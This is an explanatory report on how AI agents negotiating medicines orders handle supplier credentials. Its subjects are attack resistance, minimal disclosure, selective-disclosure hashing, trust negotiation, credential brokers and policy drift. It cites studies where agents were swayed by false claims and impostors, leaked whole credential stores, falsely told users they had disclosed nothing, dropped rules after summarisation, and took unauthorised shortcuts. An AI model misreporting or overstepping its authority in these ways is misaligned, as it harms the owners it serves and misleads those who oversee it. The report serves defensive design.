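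Louck and colleagues tested their entitlement rule as a gate in package selection. It stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and interfered with none of 348 honest choices. Much of the remaining difficulty came from using a model to extract claims from marketing prose, where the speaker and the subject don't appear in a fixed form. A verifiable credential already has fields for the issuer, the subject and the claim, so a clinic could apply the rule with an ordinary comparison. This would avoid extraction errors, though no experiment confirms that it would work better.

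The trusted-issuer list works only if the model can't change it. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, and the person posing as the owner exploited this. If the list were in an agent's memory file, an outsider could try to talk the agent into changing it. The drawback of keeping the list elsewhere is that the agent will refuse a properly authorised new issuer until a person at the clinic adds it.

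### Verification status as a data field

The result of a credential check can also get lost before the agent places an order. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that models approve an authorization claim far more often when a summary has dropped the label "unverified". For example, after a failed licence lookup, a clinic's agent might still summarise a long negotiation as "supplier licensed by the regulator", and the next model to read that line would have no sign of the failure.

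Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the particular claim. For the clinic, the verifier would record the hash of the licence, the name of each check, its result and the time. Code would copy the record unchanged whenever one component passes the case to another, so no model would have to restate it. Attaching the record to the claim matters because, in Hu's tests, a warning at the end of a text restored less caution than one beside the claim it qualified. Those tests concerned approvals, and Hu did not build or test the structured version.

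The ordering tool has to read the record itself. If only the model reads it, the status becomes more text to weigh against the supplier's account. Louck and colleagues tried something similar by labelling every package description as a statement by its publisher. The false claim still succeeded in all 72 cases, because the model repeated the label and then reasoned from the claim. With their strongest version of the labelling, 4.2% of the attacks still succeeded, and it interfered with honest choices more than deleting the offending sentence did.

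### Credential text as data

Code can read the credential for most checks and pass on only the results, so no model needs to see it. If a condition is written in prose, a separate model call with no tools can receive only that field and a fixed question, such as whether the condition requires refrigerated storage. Code then accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" and refers anything else to a person. An instruction hidden in the field could at worst produce a wrong answer, but could not place an order or change the list of issuers.

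Treating text as data limits the actions that text can trigger, but the text can still mislead the model into a wrong answer. The false sentence about the rival package misled the model even though the model handled it entirely as data. This measure therefore protects a clinic against hidden instructions, but much less against misleading statements. A clinic can reduce the remaining risk by asking regulators to put conditions in coded fields, which would leave fewer sentences for a model to interpret.

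### A separate channel for exceptions

Regulators sometimes revoke a licence through clerical error, and the supplier then needs a way to appeal. If the only way is to persuade the clinic's agent, honest suppliers will use the same arguments as dishonest ones. The appeal should go to a named person at the clinic, who contacts the regulator using details the clinic already holds. If the regulator confirms the error, it can correct its record and the agent can repeat the lookup. If the clinic cannot wait, that person can enter an exception in the ordering system, limited to one supplier and one order.

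An agent has to check a claim through a channel that is independent of the party in question. In another of Shapira's cases, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner, and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Neither agent believed the email. They then messaged the chat account to ask whether it was genuine and took the reply "yes" as proof, although an impostor would have given the same answer. A clinic's agent makes the same mistake if it asks the supplier's agent to confirm that the revocation was an error.

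One of the two agents gave a better reason for refusing when the researcher offered other kinds of proof, such as a photograph: "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof." The reason is sound, but as Shapira and colleagues observe, refusing on that basis would also have shut out a real owner who had lost his accounts, and the agents had no trusted third party to turn to.

People who handle exceptions need protection from overload. The voice agents in Meyer and colleagues' benchmark could transfer any call to a human, and they did so in 4.1% of calls with calm customers and 7.6% with angry ones, although no task called for it. The two groups had different tasks, so anger may not explain the whole difference. At those rates, a clinic placing 1,000 orders would needlessly refer 41 to 76 of them to its staff. Staff who see mostly needless referrals may start to approve them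 without much thought, and a dishonest supplier would then get past the staff more easily than past the agent.

### Would a stricter prompt be enough?

It would be much easier for the clinic to write a stricter prompt telling its agent never to accept a revoked licence, whatever the supplier says. Anthropic found that better prompts reduced Claudius's habit of giving unwise discounts, and that telling it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer was among the most useful changes. But those gains came mostly in dealings with customers who were acting in good faith, and staff who set out to trick Claudius still found ways to do so.

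Hu asked models to approve or refuse requests, such as giving a contractor access to data, and instructed them to treat an asserted authorization as insufficient unless someone had explicitly verified it. The instruction worked as intended on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, where removing the "unverified" label no longer raised approvals. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the label raised approvals by more than it had without the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B became so strict that it refused many harmless requests even when their authorization was labeled "verified". A clinic using such a model could turn away licensed suppliers and run short of medicines.

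These were small models, well behind those available in late 2026, and the test concerned approvals. Larger models probably follow such an instruction more closely. But in the package experiments, which gave no strict instruction, a false claim swayed claude-opus-5 in 60% of cases and never swayed gpt-5.5, so recent models still differ widely in how they respond to argument. A clinic that relied on its prompt would have to test it with both persuasive and honest suppliers, and repeat both tests whenever it changed the model. A block in the ordering tool would not need this retesting, because it refuses a revoked licence whichever model is used.

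## Why do agents reveal credentials that nobody needs?

The measures that protect the clinic from a bad licence do nothing to stop the supplier's agent from over-disclosing.

In the November exchange, the agent volunteered the bank reference and the staff record. It could also have revealed both by complying with a form that demanded them from every new supplier. Such a form may be honest, but *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (Buldini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) counts overcollection as a threat whether or not the verifier does it deliberately. Some verifiers do have a motive, and *Loyal Agents* (2026) deals with counterparties who probe for information to use against an agent's owner. For example, a clinic that knew the supplier was short of cash could hold out for a lower price.

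The API key is a separate problem, because it is a bearer secret and no verifier has a legitimate use for it.

### The least sensitive set that will do

The correct choice for a holder is to reveal the least sensitive set of claims that satisfies the verifier. Let *C* be all the claims the holder could reveal, let *V(D)* = 1 if the set *D* satisfies the verifier's policy, and let *w(c)* be a weight for the sensitivity of claim *c*. The holder should then choose the set *D* that minimises

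*w(D)* = Σ *w(c)*, summed over every *c* in *D*, subject to *D* ⊆ *C* and *V(D)* = 1

Suppose that the medicines licence contains four claims that the supplier can reveal separately, and that the supplier's owner has chosen these weights:

| What the supplier could reveal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Licence: company name | 1 |
| Licence: product categories | 1 |
| Licence: conditions of supply | 1 |
| Licence: home address of the responsible pharmacist | 20 |
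| Company registration | 1 |
| Bank reference | 30 |
| Staff record | 100 |
| API key | ∞ |

The clinic has to see the company name, the product categories and the conditions to match the licence to the order. Sending anything else only raises the total weight, so the answer is those three claims, with a weight of 3. If the supplier could send the licence only as a whole, the lowest possible weight would be 23. Sending everything except the key has a weight of 154.

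The weights matter more when several sets of documents would satisfy the clinic. Suppose the clinic also wants proof of the supplier's registered address and accepts either the company registration or the bank reference, since both state the address. Neither choice includes an unnecessary document, but the registration raises the total weight to 4 and the bank reference raises it to 33.

The owner has to set these weights. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that acceptable disclosure can vary between users in the same context. A supplier that publishes its accounts might give the bank reference a weight of 1. It should be more reluctant to lower the weight of the staff record, because that record describes other people.

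The formula takes the verifier's policy as given, which is a weakness when the verifier asks for too much. If the clinic demands the staff record, every set that satisfies the policy contains it. The supplier therefore needs its own limit, such as a maximum weight of 10 for a first order, above which its software refuses the request or refers it to a person. Adding the weights can also understate the harm, because two claims that are harmless separately may identify someone together.

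### Completing the task too thoroughly

Developers train models to complete tasks, and an unnecessary attachment rarely makes a task fail. A model that has learned to be thorough may therefore respond to a request for "proof that you are authorised" by sending anything that might help.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It tested web agents on 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a forum and GitLab, a site for sharing code. Each task came with an invented chat, email thread or note that mixed the facts the agent needed with private ones it did not, such as a medical appointment or a home address. The researchers counted a leak whenever an agent used an unnecessary fact. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that required a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that required adding a product to a wish list. Long free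 text gives an agent more room for unnecessary detail. A clinic that requests three named claims therefore leaves an agent less room to reveal extra information than one that asks for "proof".

A prompt that explained which data was sensitive and gave worked examples reduced the leaks:

| Model | Tasks with a leak, before | Tasks with a leak, after | Tasks completed, before | Tasks completed, after |
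|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| gpt-4-turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| llama-3.2-90b | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

Every model completed fewer tasks with this prompt, mostly because it refused harmless requests. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The private facts were mainly personal. The researchers list an API key among their examples of sensitive data but do not report leaks of keys separately. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out that AgentDAM counts any use of a sensitive fact as a leak, whoever receives it.

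Extra disclosure does not seem to help agents finish their work. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran shopping agents 1,080 times on the live Amazon and eBay sites. The requests mixed useful details with irrelevant ones, such as a divorce or a salary. When the researchers removed the irrelevant details by hand before the agent started, task success rose by up to 17.9%. But in the AgentDAM experiments, using gpt-4o to filter the data beforehand gave unsatisfactory results. The results may differ because the *SPILLage* researchers already knew which details were irrelevant.

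### What the model has read, it can write

If the supplier's agent loads its whole credential store to find the licence, the bank reference and the API key also enter its model's context, and nothing prevents the model from including them in its output.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested how a fact that an agent has read affects what it does later. An agent first did a task on one website, where it came across a private fact about its user. It then did a task on another website, which offered options matching the possible facts and a general option that revealed nothing. In one case, the agent looked up the user's role in a trade union, then registered the user for a community event. It could register the user through the union or without naming any organisation. The user had told it beforehand not to tell any website about other accounts or personal details.

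In 61.1% of 7,630 sessions, agents running on six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chose the option that revealed a private fact they had read on the first website. The researchers varied the fact and shuffled the options. Agents that had read a different fact chose the same option in only 1.2% of sessions. Agents that had skipped the first website chose the general option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for agents that had read something private.

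The facts were invented and none was a credential, though some concerned credentials, such as which second factor protected an account. The leak also came through a click. If the clinic's supplier portal had a separate entrance for each bank's customers, the supplier's agent could reveal its bank by choosing one, and a filter on outgoing text would miss this. Roh and colleagues likewise found that shopping agents overshared about five times as often through clicks and other actions as through typed text.

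Agents leaked a fact much more often when their first task had required it. Shahriar and colleagues scored leakage as the percentage points by which an agent chose the revealing option more often than one that had never seen the fact. The average score was 70.7 when the first task required the fact and 32.0 when the agent could do the task without using it. Agents had written the fact into their notes in 93.3% of sessions where the task required it and 25.5% of sessions where it did not. Once the fact was in the notes, they leaked it at similar rates, 81.3% and 84.8% respectively. The researchers did not add or remove notes to test their effect, so this does not prove that the notes caused the leaks, but it is a good reason for an agent to open only the licence when the clinic asks for a licence.

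*GapLeak* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a design in which one model filters the user's data so that a second model sees only what the task requires. In GapLeak's own experiments, instructing an agent to use less data reduced disclosure only partly and lowered task success, because the agent could still open the sensitive sources. The supplier is better protected if its agent cannot open the staff record during a sale.

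### Relevance is left to the model

Few owners write down which documents each request requires, so the model has to decide which are relevant while also completing the task. It may identify the right documents and still reveal others.

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to questions about privacy with their behavior in 493 cases. In one, an agent had to write to a user's manager after reading a calendar that showed a lunch with a recruiter. GPT-4 correctly answered 97.6% of questions about whether sharing such information was acceptable, but leaked it in 26.4% of its messages. Telling it to preserve privacy lowered this only to 24.5%. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8% of the questions correctly but leaked information in 38.3% of cases.

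The right answer to every question was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The gap may overstate how well the models understood privacy. The models also wrote only the final message, after a GPT-4 agent had gathered the information. The cases involved personal and professional information, and these models are now old.

AgentTell shows a similar gap in newer models. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it then revealed it in 784 of them (56.7%). Claude wrote that it was proceeding "without sharing this plan info with the new site" and opened the guide for the user's subscription plan. Agents may have applied the instruction only to what they wrote, without recognizing that a click could also disclose something. Attaching a staff record is a more obvious disclosure, so agents might do it less often.

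An owner cannot rely on the agent to report the mistake. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account details. A supplier that wants to know what its agent revealed should keep a copy of every outgoing presentation and a log of the agent's actions on websites.

### Leaks by the models of 2026

More capable models still disclose too much, although some do it much less than others. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies on a shopping list that also contained personal items. For each request, they specified what the agent had to share and what it had to leave out. An output was useful if it included everything the agent had to share, and it leaked if it included anything the agent had to leave out. An agent that sent nothing would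 therefore avoid leaking but fail the task.

On average, the agents leaked in 67.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and included everything required in 81.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% and included everything required in 96.6%. Three simple protective measures cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points in the runs where agents attempted the task, and usefulness also rose. Protection therefore doesn't always reduce task completion, although it did in AgentDAM.

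*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 office tasks. Claude Opus 5 leaked information in 32.5% of tasks with Claude Code and 43.6% with OpenClaw, another agent program. GPT-6 Astra leaked information in 36.9% or 45.0% of tasks, depending on the software, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. All 12 combinations completed more than 93% of the tasks. In one case, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send an update on a job candidate, and the agent included the candidate's background check in its message to the hiring manager. The supplier's agent would make a similar mistake if it sent the staff record to the clinic.

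Neither benchmark measures how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for situations in which other models leaked, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. The rankings of agents are therefore more informative than the percentages.

Across all 12 combinations, agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences that Guo and colleagues had marked as protected and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 29.4% of US social security numbers and 17.1% of credit-card details. Agents built on Claude and GPT-6 also protected passwords comparatively well. Models apparently recognise a card number as sensitive more readily than an ordinary fact that shouldn't be shared in that context. The benchmark included no verifiable credentials, but the supplier's agent might likewise guard its API key better than its bank reference, which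 looks like any other business letter.

Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of tasks when Guo and colleagues ran each task once, and leaked at least once on 46.0% of tasks when they ran each task five times. If every run had carried an independent 32.5% chance of a leak, the second figure would have been 86%. Leaks therefore tend to recur on the same tasks, so a supplier could find many of the risky requests by testing its agent on the requests it receives most often.

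### A credential store in an email field

In the starkest example, from *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), an agent revealed bearer secrets that nobody had asked for. Kirk and Daly set up a mock website for a pie business and told the agent to fill in the site's inquiry form. The agent's system prompt mentioned that it had access to a credential management tool. In the email address field, the agent entered its whole credential store, including passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens, separated by commas.

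This test shows very little about current systems. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual restrictions. Kirk and Daly do not report how many times they ran the test or how other models handled the same form. They work for Okta, which sells identity products, including tools for controlling agents, so they had a commercial reason to publicise a striking failure. In their other tests, agents built on Claude often noticed risky requests, and one refused to write code that would have exposed credentials.

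Another of their tests shows why noticing the risk may not be enough. A user asked in a chat for a Gmail account's refresh token, a long-lived secret that can be used to obtain new access. The agent supplied it and only afterwards warned, correctly, that the chat had exposed the token and that the user should revoke it.

### Selective disclosure with salted hashes

With an ordinary signature, deleting the pharmacist's address from the licence would make the signature check fail. Selective disclosure solves this by having the issuer sign a hash of each claim instead of the claim itself. Buldini and colleagues describe how this works in SD-JWT, a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. For the four-claim licence, the steps are:

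1. The regulator's software draws a long random number, or salt, for each claim. The salts are *r*₁ to *r*₄.

2. It hashes each claim *c* together with its salt, so that *d*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ). This produces four hashes, *d*₁ to *d*₄.

3. It puts the hashes into the licence in place of the claims and signs the result. Its own identifier, the expiry date, the supplier's public key and the pointer to the revocation record stay readable, because every verifier needs them.

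4. It gives the supplier the signed licence and, separately, the four claims with their salts.

5. The supplier's software sends the clinic the signed licence, along with the company name, product categories and conditions of supply and the salts for these three claims. It keeps back the pharmacist's address and its salt.

6. The clinic's verifier checks the signature, hashes each claim it has received with its salt, and looks for the result among the signed hashes. It then checks the dates, revocation and the remaining points as usual.

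If the supplier changed a product category, the new hash would not appear in the signed licence. The clinic sees *d*₄ but cannot work out the address from it. If the hash had no salt, the clinic could find the address by hashing every address in the country, which an ordinary computer could do in minutes. A long random salt makes the number of combinations far too large to try.

The clinic can still tell that the licence has a fourth claim, and Buldini and colleagues warn that a verifier may draw conclusions from the number of hidden claims. They propose replacing the list of hashes with an accumulator, a single fixed-length value that represents all the claims. The holder supplies a short proof for each claim it reveals, and the verifier cannot tell how many others exist. This also makes the presentation 93% smaller when the holder reveals one claim out of 100.

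Selective disclosure makes it possible to withhold the address, but somebody still has to decide that the clinic does not need it. A model that has all four claims and their salts can send all four, and the clinic's verifier will accept them. The salts also add text that the model could miscopy, and one wrong character would make a claim fail the check. It is safer if the clinic lists the claims it wants, and ordinary code at the supplier compares the list with the owner's rules and assembles the presentation.

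A dishonest holder can also abuse the technique. If the supplier may hide the conditions of supply, it can conceal a ban on selling to premises without refrigerated storage. To prevent this, the clinic has to insist on seeing the conditions, or the regulator has to keep them readable. The technique doesn't help with the bank reference, because the bank signed the letter as a whole.

### Asking the owner

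When a verifier asks for too much, the software can stop and ask the owner. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser add-on that masks private information on a web page before an agent uses it. For highly sensitive information, it pauses the agent until the user allows or denies access. Participants in a 14-person study perceived less risk with the add-on and reported no more mental effort.

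The add-on runs a small model on the user's own computer to find private information. Its average accuracy was 75.4%, so it would miss some sensitive items or flag harmless ones. The study measured how people felt about the protection, which doesn't show how much they disclosed. A busy supplier would also need rules for routine requests so that approvals don't overload its staff.

### Trust negotiation

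Computer scientists worked on rules of this kind long before language-model agents existed. In *Automated Trust Negotiation* (2000), William Winsborough, Kent Seamons and Vicki Jones proposed a way for two programs that do not know each other to exchange sensitive credentials. Each credential has its own release policy, which states what the other side must show first. The clinic and the supplier might use these:

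| Holder | Credential | What the other side must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Company registration | Nothing |
| Supplier | Medicines licence | A healthcare registration |
| Supplier | Bank reference | A signed confidentiality agreement |
| Supplier | Staff record | Not available to customers |
| Clinic | Healthcare registration | A company registration |

The clinic's program requests the supplier's medicines licence, and the supplier's program replies that it first needs a healthcare registration. The clinic's program shows its healthcare registration only to registered companies, so the supplier sends its company registration. The clinic then sends its healthcare registration, the supplier sends the licence, and the order can go ahead. An exchange is safe if each party sends a credential only after receiving whatever that credential's release policy requires.

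The release policies change which credentials are in the least sensitive set. The clinic's trust policy does not require the company registration, but without it the clinic would not identify itself, so the supplier would not release the licence. This raises the minimum weight for the supplier from 3 to 4.

Winsborough, Seamons and Jones compared two strategies. With the eager strategy, each side sends every credential as soon as its release policy allows. This is simple, but if the clinic has signed a confidentiality agreement, the supplier sends the bank reference even when the order doesn't require it. With the parsimonious strategy, the two sides exchange requests until they find a sequence that works before sending the credentials in it. This discloses fewer credentials, but the requests can reveal something about what each side holds.

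Some negotiations cannot succeed under either strategy. If the clinic showed its healthcare registration only to licensed wholesalers, while the supplier showed its licence only to registered healthcare providers, neither could go first. A person would have to relax one of the policies.

Ordinary code can enforce release policies, so the clinic's agent could not talk the supplier's agent into an exception. But a release policy specifies who may see a credential, not whether a particular order requires it. A genuine clinic that had signed a confidentiality agreement could ask for the bank reference with every order, and the policy would allow it even when the order did not require it. Both sides also need policies that software can read, but many suppliers will instead face a web form with a box marked "supporting documents". The benchmarks for language-model agents described here do not test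 this kind of negotiation.

### Brokers for bearer secrets

An API key needs a different arrangement, because its owner wants the agent to use it without showing it to anyone. A credential broker is a separate program that keeps the key and uses it on the agent's behalf. When the supplier's agent needs to check stock, its model writes a request such as "look up item 114" without the key. If the broker permits this operation, it adds the key, sends the request to the ordering system and returns only the stock level. The model cannot paste the key into a form because the key never enters its context.

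Kirk and Daly recommend the same principle, and their point that an agent cannot expose a secret it never received holds regardless of what Okta sells. But the agent must also have no other way to get the secret. They note that OpenClaw can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent itself can read. In one of their tests, an agent without a browser tool reached a website through a command-line program. The supplier should therefore run the broker under a separate account or on another machine, so that the agent's commands cannot open the broker's files. The broker must also remove the key from error messages and other replies before the model reads them.

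Even then, the model can misuse the key without seeing it. If the broker accepts any request to the ordering system, a customer's agent could persuade the supplier's agent to cancel someone else's order. The supplier can reduce this risk by limiting the broker to a few operations, such as checking stock and preparing quotes. A broker cannot protect the bank reference this way, because the reference is useful only if the recipient can read it.

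## Why does the same trust policy give different answers over time?

A trust policy protects the clinic only if its agent applies it the same way each time. In the two November orders, the agent first refused a company registration and later accepted one. This is an example of policy drift, but its cause is not clear from these orders.

*Faramesh*, a 2026 design for controlling what agents may do, defines the consistency that a deterministic verifier provides. *Faramesh* (2026) requires that

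*Eval*₁(*A*, *P*, *S*) = *Eval*₂(*A*, *P*, *S*)

where *A* is the proposed action, *P* is the policy, *S* is the relevant state of the world, and the subscripts mark two separate evaluations. For the clinic, *A* includes the credential on offer, and *S* includes the date and the regulator's status record. If the regulator revokes a licence between two orders, *S* has changed, so a new verdict is correct and is not drift.

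An agent's verdicts can vary by chance, or because the conversation has grown long, software has summarised it, or the model has changed. The clinic can measure any of these effects by submitting the same credential under the same policy at different times and comparing the verdicts.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the identical request many times, each in a fresh conversation |
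| A long conversation | Submit the credential at, say, the 5th, 20th and 50th message |
| A summary | Submit it just before and just after the software summarises the conversation |
| A model update | Submit it to the old model and to the new one |

Every test needs to be repeated. If the agent accepts a company registration at random 30% of the time, the probability that it refuses once and then accepts is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, so the two November orders could easily differ by chance. The clinic would need about 62 runs before the change and 62 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong acceptances from 10% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

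### Chance differences between identical decisions

Identical requests can produce different answers even at a temperature of 0, when software always takes the most probable next token. Computers round their arithmetic, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware and the other requests the provider is processing. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, warns that a change in one token can change the rest of a response. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of 0.

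According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding has a negligible effect for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The clinic should therefore expect answers to vary more for a licence with an ambiguous condition about refrigerated storage than for one whose status is plainly "revoked".

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and found that about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's runs and 9% of llama3.1-8b's gave distinct outputs. These figures don't measure how often a verdict changes, because two refusals worded differently also count as distinct outputs.

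In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) ran 50 authorization queries 20 times each. A model that decided by itself whether to allow an action gave the same verdict all 20 times on only 32% of the queries. In their own system, the model answers predefined questions, such as whether the user's request justifies the recipient of a payment, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. The share of queries with the same verdict all 20 times rose only to 42%, because the model's answers still varied.

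Twenty identical verdicts are a demanding standard, because a query with a 5% chance of the less common verdict would meet it only about 36% of the time. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) instead reports how often individual decisions changed. When models labelled the same records again to determine who could see them, between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions changed (0.5% to 4.9%), depending on the configuration.

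Even a small error rate makes at least one error likely over enough decisions. If each decision agrees with the policy with probability *q*, and errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in *n* decisions is 1 − *q*^*n*. At 98% agreement and 50 decisions, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

The 98% is only an illustration, but *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) reports a measured value. Qwen3.5-27B judged 1,215 requests under written permission policies and got 99.1% right, with ten wrong refusals and one wrong approval. At these rates, the chance of at least one error in 50 decisions would be about 37%, and the chance of at least one wrong approval would be about 4%. The estimate for approvals rests on a single case, so the true figure could be several times higher. The requests concerned permissions, such as access to a shared folder, not credentials.

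Errors may also cluster. If a model always misjudges one supplier's licence and no others, a clinic that places all 50 orders with that supplier gets 50 wrong verdicts, while clinics that don't use it get none. In that extreme case, if 2% of clinics use the supplier, only 2% would see any error, rather than the 64% expected if each order had an independent 2% chance of error.

### Long conversations

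A long negotiation adds text that competes with the policy for the model's attention. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this at temperature 0 in 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each agent read a file with eight formatting rules (three requirements and five prohibitions), then investigated a fault in a web application. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the required incident number.

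Forbidden behaviour increased in this way in three of the four models for which Gamage tracked individual rules. Gemma 4 31B obeyed the rules almost perfectly throughout. The amount of text predicted failures, but the number of turns alone had a negligible effect. A clinic should therefore record how much text the model has received, including long tool descriptions, as well as how many messages the two agents have exchanged.

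The result suggests a risk for trust policies, because "never order on a revoked licence" is a prohibition. An agent might keep adding a required line such as "policy checked" to its orders while ignoring the rule, and a monitor checking only for that line would miss the problem. Formatting rules are a weak proxy for credential rules, though, and models may follow a rule about medicines more reliably than one about bullet points.

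An agent can also break a rule that it still remembers. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) copied each conversation into two branches, asking the model to state the rule in one and giving it the next task in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule it broke. To test whether its agent will insist that suppliers have a medicines licence, a clinic therefore has to offer it a company registration instead and see whether the order goes through. Asking whether the agent remembers the rule is not enough, because it may remember the rule and still place the order.

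Yet Zhu and Yuan found little decline on average. Across seven models, the average rate of completing the task while keeping the rule was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 62.4% and fell ten points over those turns, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash never failed. Most of the failures thus occurred because models did not follow the rule reliably even at the start, and a clinic that compared only early and late verdicts would miss them.

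Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token were from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. If *D* is this distance and Δ*D* is its change from one turn to the next, their simplest model is

Δ*D* = *a* + *bD* + noise

When *b* is negative, a large distance *D* tends to shrink, so *D* settles around −*a*/*b*. The estimated level for LLaMA-3.1-8B was 20.4, and reminders of the user's goal lowered it to 17.6.

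An agent can still be unsafe after its rate of wrong acceptances levels off. If the rate settled at 20%, the agent would still accept one bad credential in five. The conversations in the experiments lasted only about ten turns, too few to rule out a slow rise later, and other models may behave differently from GPT-4.1. The results give a reason to test each model at several conversation lengths instead of assuming that it will steadily get worse.

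### Summaries that drop the rule

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can read at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, many agent programs replace the conversation with a model-written summary, a step developers call compaction. The clinic's summary on 20 November might read "supplier reliable, three deliveries on time" and omit the rule that a company registration is not enough. The agent could then accept the registration on 24 November without ignoring any rule in its context.

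In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured this effect with seven models. Each agent had a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, and later received a request that would break it. No agent broke the rule while its full text was in the conversation. After the conversation was summarized once, agents broke it in 30% of episodes. Three other models judged whether the rule was still present in 81 of the summaries. By majority vote, they found it in 18, and the agent never broke the rule in those cases. When the rule was missing, the agent broke it 40% of the time.

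Chen also edited summaries to test whether the missing rule was the cause. GLM-5.1 committed violations in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen put it back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly reports violations in 87% of runs when a summary left out the limits on the agent's authority and 0% when it kept them. Shortening the conversation therefore did not lead to violations as long as the summary kept the rules.

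Rules specific to one organisation are the most vulnerable. In Chen's tests, violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points after a summary, compared with 6 points for norms that models already learn in training, such as not revealing a social security number. A clinic's list of acceptable licences is also vulnerable, because a model doesn't learn in training which issuer that clinic trusts.

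Newer models also lose rules when they write summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating and a prompt that explicitly asked them to preserve constraints in their summaries. On average, the first summary lacked about one rule and the tenth lacked about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. These runs do not show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the cheating began before the first summary.

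How often summaries drop an instruction depends heavily on the setting. Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions into long transcripts and found that summaries kept only 17% of them. Many of these transcripts joined unrelated conversations, which probably made a single instruction easier to lose than it would be in one continuous negotiation with a supplier.

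### Model updates

A provider can replace the model behind an agent while the clinic's policy stays the same. The new model may be better on average and still fail on a credential that the old one handled correctly. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) ran each test item 50 times before and after updates to commercial models. Even where the average improved, the updated models did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of items. In every combination of update and benchmark, performance improved on some items and got worse on others.

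The clinic cannot easily predict which credentials an update will affect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared possible warning signs, including the model's confidence, and found none that worked across all tasks, so the clinic would have to rerun its test cases.

Chatbots can also change between announced releases. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' daily answers to the same political questions. On several days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its training cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its answers to the political questions changed on exactly those days. Mistral's answers changed when its chat interface changed. These were chat products, and a fixed model version that a business uses through an API may be more stable.

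A single before-and-after test can be misleading about why an answer changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, and suggests that the provider made an unannounced change. But the trial was small and manual, and the one failure could also have been chance.

### Stable overreach in the Authorization Drift Benchmark

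An agent can repeatedly exceed its authority without its behaviour changing over time. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that the agent had no authority to take. In one task, agents had to draft a follow-up email. The contact record they already had was enough, but some also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox. In this benchmark, drift means making at least one unauthorized tool call.

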